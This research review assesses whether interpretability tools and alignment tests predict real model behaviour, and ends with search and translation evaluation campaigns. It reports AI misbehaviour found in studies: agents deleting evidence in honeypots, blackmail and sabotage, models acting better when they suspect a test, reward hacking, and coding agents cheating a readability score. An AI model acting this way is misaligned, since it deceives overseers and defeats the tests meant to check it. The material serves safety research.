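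Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the agent identified which facts a rule used. Relevance patching had an uplift of 16.8 points on this intermediate score for the models with no explanation, compared with 4.7 points on prediction accuracy. To predict a decision, the agent needed both the right facts and the exact cut-offs, such as how expensive a car had to be, and the tool helped less with the cut-offs.

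The other tools failed because their output had little to do with the decision. The researchers used each tool's output to give every fact an importance score, then tested what explained the variation in the scores. Whether the fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation for relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens and almost none for the SAE features. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. For example, the tool showed that the model had read the car's colour, whether or not the colour affected the decision.

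The rules were simple and the model was small. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in harder, real audits. Their argument is reasonable if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, but they are not always easier.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. They compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after this fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of random web pages unrelated to the behaviour. The average difference in activity still revealed the topic of the training.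 For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary".

An agent that saw these differences and could use five prompts identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the differences managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The researchers found few or no similar traces of the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A tool that works by detecting such traces could therefore miss a behaviour that arose during a model's normal training.

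Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a "model organism" (a model with a planted behaviour) affects how easily that behaviour can be detected. They used seven methods to train small models in three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. A stronger habit might be easier to detect, so they adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

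Activation oracles still gave very different results depending on how the model had learned the habit. They revealed it about 41% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The figure was about 11% when the researchers blended the habit into a model's normal training, which is probably the most realistic method. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise.

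No training method was the hardest for every tool, habit and base model. Szablewski and colleagues therefore call models built with a single method "weak proxies for interpretability progress". They used models of only about a billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in larger ones.

The two studies disagree about a simple remedy, mixing unrelated examples into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues used equal numbers of unrelated and relevant examples, and the activation oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. The results may differ partly because unrelated data also weakened the planted behaviour in some of the first study's models, whereas the second study kept the behaviour's strength constant.

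Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is, because fine-tuning can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The original models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the starting model's level, and retraining restored much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation recovered most. Some of its poor performance in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged models.

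They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens score correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. These models have only three habits between them, so they are weaker evidence than 19 unrelated models would be.

An audit of planted behaviours can therefore overstate or understate how useful a tool is, and nobody knows which training method best imitates how unwanted behaviour arises naturally. The evidence for a tool is much stronger if it helps across many training methods than if it helps with only one.

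### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also test tools on odd behaviour that models already show. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of examples by running models on real users' prompts and having a language model flag unexpected responses. They then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

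In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

The researchers used 1,294 of these edits to test interpretability tools. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The table shows how well three agents distinguished the edits that did so from those that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

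| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. These agents are much more capable than the one in *AuditBench*, so a weak agent probably doesn't fully explain the poor results there.

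The tools changed Opus's answer on 8% to 16% of the edits, so the agents did not simply ignore them. Most of the changed answers switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The researchers think this happened because the tools showed which concepts were active but not which ones caused the behaviour. They checked 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause for only three. This limitation matters less for many planted behaviours, because they can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for a word that is active inside the model but absent from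 the prompt. The causes of the natural behaviours, however, were usually in the prompt, where the agent could read them without a tool.

The test is a limited measure of usefulness, because anyone who can run the model can try an edit instead of predicting its effect. The researchers accept this and present the test as a proxy for questions that nobody can check by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. They also allowed only tools that read internal activity, since changing that activity would come close to running the experiment. This excluded gradients and relevance patching, which helped in *Pando*.

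The agent was also given a possible cause to assess, but an auditor has to think of one. Tools might be more useful for suggesting causes than for assessing them. To test this, the researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

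### A readability score that went with better results

The most favourable result for a proxy comes from *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which studied small statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. The researchers wanted models that an AI agent could understand from a printed description, such as an equation. They scored a model's readability as the share of questions about it that a language model answered correctly from the description alone. These questions included predicting the output for a given input and working out which input would produce a given output.

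Coding agents then wrote hundreds of new types of model, trying to improve both readability and accuracy. The researchers put ten of the best into a software package and gave it to four AI data analysts. On 13 data-analysis problems, the package raised the analysts' scores by 8% to 73% compared with standard tools, and the weakest analyst gained the most. Recommending existing packages in the same words changed three analysts' scores by less than 4%, so the improvement did not come just from the recommendation.

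This is good evidence that choosing models partly by readability produced a useful package. It is weaker evidence that readability caused the gains, because the researchers also chose the models for accuracy. They write that readability correlates strongly with downstream performance, but their correlation of 0.65 is between two sets of readability questions. The language model GPT-4o both answered the readability questions and graded the analyses, so the results could also favour descriptions that suit GPT-4o.

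The score had an advantage over the scores for SAE features because it closely resembled the real task. In both the scoring and the task, an agent used a description to work out how a model behaves. The description could also cover most or all of a small model, whereas a list of active features covers only a fragment of what a language model computes.

Even so, the coding agents found ways to cheat. Some of their models printed the answers to the readability questions in their own descriptions. These models scored much lower on 157 questions that the researchers had set aside.

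## Do alignment test scores predict behaviour outside the test?

A good score on an alignment test is fair evidence of how a model will behave on similar tests, but much weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. These tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by placing it in an invented situation where it could do harm. A search engine returns the same results for a query whether it comes from a test or a customer, but a language model may behave better if something in the scenario looks staged.

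### When a model notices the test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes a test that used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something unethical for its own benefit. In one of them, the agent learns that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action in the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so about 11% of the time. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that it might be in a test.

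Anthropic's researchers then suppressed this awareness by steering the model away from 14 directions in its internal activity. Ten were sparse autoencoder features for subjects such as fictional or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activity for an AI in conversation from that for an AI undergoing testing. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at 0% for some directions, rose to 1–5% for others, and reached 8–9% at most. Steering away from ten random features caused no misaligned actions, so the increase was probably not just damage from steering.

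The original score of 0% therefore did not validly measure how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. The score could still be perfectly reliable, since a model that always recognises the test will pass it consistently. Test awareness can also distort comparisons between models. As with missing relevance judgments, an error that affected every model equally would not change the ranking, but some models recognise tests more often than others. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4.

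Researchers can't solve this by discarding the responses that mention a test. In the compliance scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and didn't say that it suspected a test, but it deleted them once the researchers suppressed one of the directions.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* overstates the role of evaluation awareness when it concludes that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness". On a test about sabotaging research, suppressing the model's awareness raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. On another test, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the model's improvement. It could explain most of the improvement on the 100 honeypots, because 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish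 a rate of 8% from one of 11%.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour may be lower or higher than 8%. That figure is probably too high because it is close to the highest of 14 results, but it could be too low if steering did not remove all of the awareness. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the directions partly represent ethical behaviour itself.

Later system cards report the same problem. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage from the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had recognised the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also that it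 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Some of its improvement could therefore come from recognising tests.

### Training on cases like the test

Sonnet 4.5 may also have done well on the honeypots because Anthropic had trained it on very similar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what such training achieves by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across honeypots about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

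| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differ a lot from the honeypot test, where the AI has to act. In the examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

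The researchers also ran an automated audit, in which another AI system tried out a much wider range of situations. Training on honeypots had nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour on the original test but did not reduce it in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. The two kinds of training would have looked equally good from the honeypot scores alone. Hersh and colleagues' search experiment had a milder version of this problem, since most of the gain on the topics they used to choose a system disappeared on new topics.

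Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) combined with stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail.

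The quality of the examples mattered as well as their breadth. To make the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The advice examples may therefore have worked better in the audit partly because of their quality, and not only because they were unlike the test.

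An audit is also a test that a model may recognise, and it covers a limited range of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models that the blackmail scenarios did not cover, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Tests close to the training data may also miss differences between models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

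### Reward-model benchmarks

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model to give responses people prefer. Benchmarks for reward models are easier to validate than most alignment tests, because researchers can use each reward model and measure the quality of the result.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the good one highest. The researchers compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well the models worked in two uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

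For best-of-N sampling, the benchmark predicted performance on the downstream tasks well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Task score with best-of-16 | Task score after training |
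|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the language model | 9 | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6 to 42 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on a different model or trained on different prompts | 5 | 66 to 73 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The two task scores use different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable. The reward model with the highest benchmark score raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. The best result came from a reward model that ranked thirteenth on the benchmark. Across all 17 reward models, Kendall's tau calculated from the published scores is 0.66 between the benchmark and best-of-16 results, but −0.12 between the benchmark and the results of training.

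Malik and colleagues deliberately included bad and mismatched reward models, so a different selection would give different values. The two reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave the worst results in both uses. But among the nine good, matched models, a gap of almost 20 points on the benchmark made practically no difference after training.

One reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling only selects from responses the language model already writes, while training can push the model towards new responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a small reward model led a language model to write ever longer responses, while a larger one kept their length stable. The paper concludes that such weaknesses affect the outcome of training more than the reward model's score on the original RewardBench does.

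*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices in words. The two models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, yet training a language model with the first improved its performance, while training with the second made it collapse. The second reward model more often chose the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had bad reasons, compared with 40% for the first.

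The researchers therefore proposed a score that counts a choice only if both the choice and the reason are right. It correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of training, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference comes from the one reward model whose training collapsed. Across the other six in their published results, the new score correlates at about 0.81 to 0.92 and accuracy at about 0.65 to 0.81. The new score still looks better, and it would have identified the reward model that failed as a poor choice, but six or seven cases are too few to show how much better it is. The score may also favour Lai and colleagues' own reward models, because they trained these on reasons written by Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the benchmark's reference reasons and judged the answers.

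Benchmarks tend to predict better when they resemble the intended use, as in search. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train language models, then measured the language models' cultural awareness. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while one about culture explained over 60%. In *ToolRM* (2025), scores on a benchmark about calling software tools had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 results on tool-calling tasks. In both cases, the people who built the benchmark also reported the high correlation. A general benchmark can also be misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training.

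### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety score may also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check for this:

1. Collect the scores of many models on several capability benchmarks. The researchers used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
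3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Here it captured 71% of the variation. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled scores, each multiplied by the benchmark's weight.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between the capability scores and the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer.

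MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so these alignment measures looked much like additional capability benchmarks. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and present this as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

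When safety scores correlate strongly with capability, a higher score is poor evidence that a particular safety method works. The improvement in safety may still be real, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Researchers testing a safety method should compare models of similar capability or adjust the scores for capability. A low correlation does not validate a safety test, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

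Greater capability can also make a model look less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons. AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, rates a model as safer if it tries a task and fails than if it succeeds, so an incompetent model can look safe.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this kind of check to tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, has a model read records of what an agent did and label them safe or unsafe. Models' R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.76 with their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when R-Judge was scored by F1, its official metric. The correlation was only 0.16 when R-Judge was scored by the share of safe records that a model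 correctly called safe. F1 is also a weak metric because a program that labels everything unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

The number of models tested also affects the correlations. The correlation between MMLU scores and the share of safe records correctly labelled was 0.85 with the first nine models, but 0.16 with 20. The correlation between this share and AgentHarm scores was −0.64 with seven models, an apparent trade-off, but 0.02 with 18.

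More capable models were not consistently safer. They tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40. After adjusting for capability, they still found large differences between models from different companies. So these safety scores do not just reflect capability, at least as measured by MMLU and a test of graduate-level science.

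Wang and colleagues also tested whether one safety score predicts another. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with how well models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13, although 19 models are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

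## What do shared evaluation campaigns contribute?

A shared evaluation campaign is a recurring event in which many groups run their methods on the same data and a neutral organiser scores them. In most of the interpretability and alignment studies described so far, one team chose the data, picked the methods to compare and reported the results. Search researchers began using campaigns for several of these jobs more than thirty years ago. The campaigns produced large test collections and common scores, but were much less successful with experiments that involved users.

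### One year at TREC

NIST, the US standards institute, held the first TREC in 1992 and has repeated it every year. It consists of tracks, each with its own search task, data and metric. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, describe a cycle that takes a full year:

1. Researchers propose new tracks at the November workshop, and a committee chooses the next year's tracks in December.
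2. Over the winter, the people in charge of each track find or build a collection of documents. Participants receive it around March.
3. The organisers release the queries in late spring. Each group runs its system on them and sends in its ranked lists, usually within six to eight weeks, which leaves little time to adjust a system to the queries.
4. Assessors judge the pooled documents over the summer. For many tracks NIST hires former intelligence analysts, but the head of a genomics track won a separate grant to pay biomedical experts.
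5. Groups get their scores in early autumn and meet in November to discuss what worked and what failed.
6. The following February, NIST puts the queries and judgments on its website, and anyone can use the collection from then on.

Participants may publish their results but not use them in advertising. The number of participating groups rose from 25 in 1992 to 117 in 2005, then fell to 56 in 2008.

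TREC also served as a model for other campaigns. Sauter and colleagues recount that Japan's NTCIR began in 1999 and takes place every 18 months, and that Europe's CLEF grew out of a TREC track on searching across languages and became independent in 2000. Both are still active. *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation* (Ruiz-Dolz, 2026) lists 14 tasks for the current round, and CLEF's *Call for Papers* is for its 17th conference.

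NIST's *Call for Participation* lists seven TREC tracks for 2026. Most involve language models, with tasks such as writing reports from news articles or predicting which of many models will answer a question correctly. NIST has also merged two sister campaigns, one on video and one on language processing, back into TREC.

### What one research group cannot supply

In the late 1980s, Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic search, tried to persuade the database company DIALOG to adopt his methods. The company hesitated because nobody had tested them on a large collection. The largest test collection then in common use had about 12,000 documents. Two British researchers had proposed a much larger one in 1975, along with the idea of pooling, but never got the money to build it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for the first TREC collection, which had about 750,000 documents.

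Even with enough money, a single laboratory can't easily supply the variety of systems that pooling needs, because its systems tend to share the same ideas. The judging also has to be neutral. Rowe and colleagues think a private organisation probably could not have run the workshop, and people they interviewed liked having an unbiased organiser.

Campaigns also make failures public. Papers usually report methods that worked, but TREC publishes every group's results, including the poor ones. An employee of a fairly large search company told Rowe and colleagues that he had avoided several lines of research because other groups' TREC results had already shown them to be unpromising.

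Fröbe and colleagues point out that in the traditional format, groups submit lists of results, so they have to see the test queries, and nobody can be sure that the queries did not influence their methods. Fröbe and colleagues built a platform on which groups submit programs instead, and the organiser runs them on hidden data. To test it, they ran 50 search methods on 32 tasks in less than a week.

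### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic benefits from 1991 to 2009. Many researchers did not know what they would have done without TREC, so the team could not measure savings directly. They instead used contingent valuation, a survey method that economists often use for things nobody buys or sells, such as clean air.

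The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the research of the respondent's organisation. A "yes" led to a higher amount and a "no" to a lower one. The amounts came from the formula

(M + N × V × P) × X

where M is the yearly fee for joining a data consortium ($200,000 for a company), N is the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and X is the number of years they had used TREC's resources. P started at 50% and changed with each answer. Someone at a company with ten such researchers and five years of use would first see about $4.7 million. If they said no, they would see about $2.8 million. Even with P at zero, the amount would still be $1 million, although respondents who rejected that could name their own figure.

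Respondents reported total benefits of $105 million. The researchers raised this to $153 million by assuming that non-respondents gained as much per dollar of research spending. After discounting at 7% a year, they estimated that each dollar invested in TREC returned $3.35 using the lower total and $5.07 using the higher one.

These estimates are very uncertain. Someone with only a vague idea of TREC's value may settle near the first amount they see, a bias Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited people through the mailing lists of TREC and of the main society for search research, and 83% of the 93 US respondents had attended a TREC workshop. Organisations that didn't respond probably benefited less.

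A few companies may account for much of the total. About 86% of the reported benefits came from the private sector, which had only 28 respondents. The yearly benefit to these companies rose from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which could easily reflect one large company's answer.

The report also gives two totals for the money invested in TREC, $29.0 million in its summary and $41.7 million in a later chapter. With the larger figure, benefits before discounting would be 2.5 to 3.6 times the costs instead of 3.5 to 5.1 times. TREC may well have paid for itself, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

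Rowe and colleagues also asked researchers how much web search had improved between 1999 and 2009. The researchers estimated, on average, that people could find things 215% faster and that TREC deserved 32% of the credit. These are guesses by people who build search engines, and Rowe and colleagues sensibly left them out of the total.

The evidence that systems improved on TREC's own metrics is more direct. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 study that tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly, and the researchers' own system gained 20% to 25% a year on average. But this only shows that relevance scores rose, and the search experiments described earlier suggest that higher scores don't always help people.

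### Gains that did not add up

Progress looked much worse in the following decade. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined retrieval results published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. A shorter version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers. Many reported significant improvements, but scores on TREC's standard collections showed no upward trend.

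This can happen if researchers compare their methods with weak baselines. Suppose the best known system has a MAP of 0.26. One group adds a technique to a system that scores 0.20 and reaches 0.22. Another adds a different technique to a system that scores 0.19 and reaches 0.21. Both can report a gain of about 10%, yet neither matches the best system. The techniques might not improve that system either, because it may already get the same benefit in another way.

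Armstrong and colleagues found that this was common. On a collection from 1998, a free search program called Terrier scored a MAP of 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after Terrier's release in 2005. Across all the standard collections, only three papers reported scores above the best automatic system from the original TREC event. The best of many entries probably owes some of its score to luck, but later researchers could tune their systems to the relevance judgments, which the original participants had not seen.

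The papers were also hard to compare. The survey covered only 11 basic collections, but researchers had combined and divided them into 83 versions.

Search had not stagnated everywhere, since scores on a web search task from 2003 kept rising. On the older collections, the techniques of the time may also have been close to their limit. But neither point justifies comparing results with a baseline that a free program could beat.

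TREC ended its original ad hoc search track after 1999, so most of these papers came from researchers who used the collections on their own. The annual event had published every group's scores together, but after it ended, researchers could choose which earlier results to mention. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against using a shared collection without a shared event than against evaluation campaigns themselves.

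Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still picked convenient baselines, whereas papers in language processing usually repeat a table of the best earlier results. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) describes two papers whose neural methods, he found, had beaten weak baselines but did no better than a well-tuned older method.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a public database of results. Fröbe and colleagues report that neither it nor several similar efforts caught on, although some leaderboards for single tasks have been popular. One attracted 25 submissions in a week. A disadvantage of permanent leaderboards is that each score reveals a little about the hidden test data.

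SAE researchers face a similar risk, because most of the metrics in Chanin's audit could not reliably separate similar designs. A campaign would make everyone use the same baselines, but its ranking would be close to random if it used an unreliable metric.

### What happened to the interactive track

Campaigns influence what a field measures, for better or worse. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 71% of US respondents had used TREC's evaluation methods on other data. Many TREC tracks used average precision, which probably helped make it the standard metric. But the question-answering track used reciprocal rank, because one good answer was enough. A larger problem is that almost all TREC tracks scored systems without involving users.

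The main exception was the interactive track, in which people searched with the systems. It ran from 1994 to 2002, and Hersh and colleagues compared offline scores with searchers' results as part of its 1999 round. Three groups took part in the first year and eleven in the second, but only six in each of the last three years. The ad hoc track had around 40 groups in its final years.

The track's organisers first tried to compare systems from different groups. In 1997, each group tested its own system against a shared control system, so that the organisers could allow for differences between the groups' searchers. *TREC-6 Interactive Track Report* (Over, 1998) found that the search topic affected the results most. The differences among systems were statistically significant overall, but no pairwise difference was.

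The next year, eight groups tested 15 systems under a design that allowed comparisons only within each group (Over, *TREC-7 Interactive Track Report*). The track had given up comparison between groups, which is the main attraction of a campaign. By 2001, six teams were observing people who searched the open internet and could often choose their own tasks (Hersh and Over, *TREC-2001 Interactive Track Report*). These studies were more realistic but even harder to compare.

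The required experiments were small. NIST's *Interactive Track* gives the minimum in one round as 12 searchers answering 8 questions each, or 96 searches. With the 20-minute limit per search that Hersh and colleagues used, this takes up to 32 hours. That is a lot of work for one group, but even the 144 searches in Hersh and colleagues' experiment were too few to detect a moderate difference between systems.

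Relevance judgments are expensive too, so cost alone doesn't explain the track's decline. Researchers can reuse those judgments to score any later system, but they need new searchers for every new system, because a record of 12 people using one search engine is little help in predicting how they would do with the next. Kelly (2009), in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, adds that people differ in knowledge, motivation and expectations, so it is difficult to give them all the same experience.

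Researchers also valued the track less than most other tracks. Of the 35 survey respondents who had used its results, 26% rated them very important for their research, compared with 77% of the 61 who had used results from the ad hoc track. Among the 13 tracks in the survey, only the spam track had a lower share.

A campaign can keep users in its evaluation by running the experiment as a live event. Sauter and colleagues describe the Video Browser Showdown, where people using different search tools compete to find a particular scene in a large video collection, and a system scores their answers. However, the score reflects both the tool's quality and its operator's skill, and a tool that appears a year later has to wait for the next contest.

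TREC is now trying a cheaper approach in one of its new tracks for 2026, which tests programs that simulate users. In its call, NIST says that the field has no standard way to validate these programs. A simulated user is another proxy, so researchers would have to compare it with real people before relying on it.

### A contest for metrics

In most campaigns, the contestants are systems and the metric is fixed. Machine translation also has a contest in which the metrics compete. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has run one since 2008. It works roughly like this:

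1. Research groups translate the same texts with their systems for WMT's main translation task.
2. Other groups submit metrics, which score these translations without access to the human ratings.
3. People rate the translations.
4. The organisers measure how well each metric agrees with the ratings, both for whole systems and for individual passages.

One measure of agreement is the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the human raters put in the same order.

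The contest made the faults of BLEU, the most popular metric, hard to ignore. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, so it can penalise a good translation for using different words. The organisers subtitled their 2022 report *Stop Using BLEU* after metrics based on neural networks agreed much better with human ratings than BLEU did.

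Researchers have also used the contest's data to question its methods. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few unusually bad systems can make a metric look much better than it is. Almost any metric can separate a very bad system from a good one, which raises its correlation with human judgments even if it can't rank the good systems. One failed reward model had a similar effect in Lai and colleagues' comparison.

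The human ratings needed validation too. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues compared crowd workers with professional translators and found that the two groups ranked systems differently. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. WMT's metrics task then adopted the professionals' method for its main language pairs. Translators mark each error in a passage, which usually loses five points for a major error and one for a minor error. If the organisers had kept using the crowd workers' ratings, they could have marked metrics down for agreeing with the professionals.

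Repeating the contest every year is useful because systems change. A metric that works well for older translation systems may fail on newer ones, especially if developers have trained the new systems to score well on it. A single validation study can't detect this. But WMT compares metrics with ratings of translation quality, so it doesn't test how well a translation serves its readers, such as whether a higher-scoring translation of a repair manual helps anyone repair a machine.

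TREC introduced a similar evaluation called AutoJudge in 2026. Groups submit programs that judge relevance automatically, and the organisers rank the programs by how well they agree with human assessors. The programs' labels are due before the human judgments are available, so the programs can't copy them.

NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) allows automatic metrics, but requires each proposal to explain how the organisers will validate them. It adds that correlation with past TREC rankings "is not sufficient to validate a new evaluation". This makes sense, because a metric that ranks old systems correctly may still favour new ones that use the same language model as the metric.

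### Interpretability's first competitions

Interpretability has had a few events of this kind. In 2024, a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested whether tools could help people find trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch on a photograph, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four of the entries. The entries set a new record for helping crowd workers identify trojans, but people still could not identify them reliably.

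This competition measured what people could do with the tools, which few interpretability benchmarks attempt. The task was much narrower than a real audit, since the organisers had planted the trojans and the participants knew they were looking for trojans.

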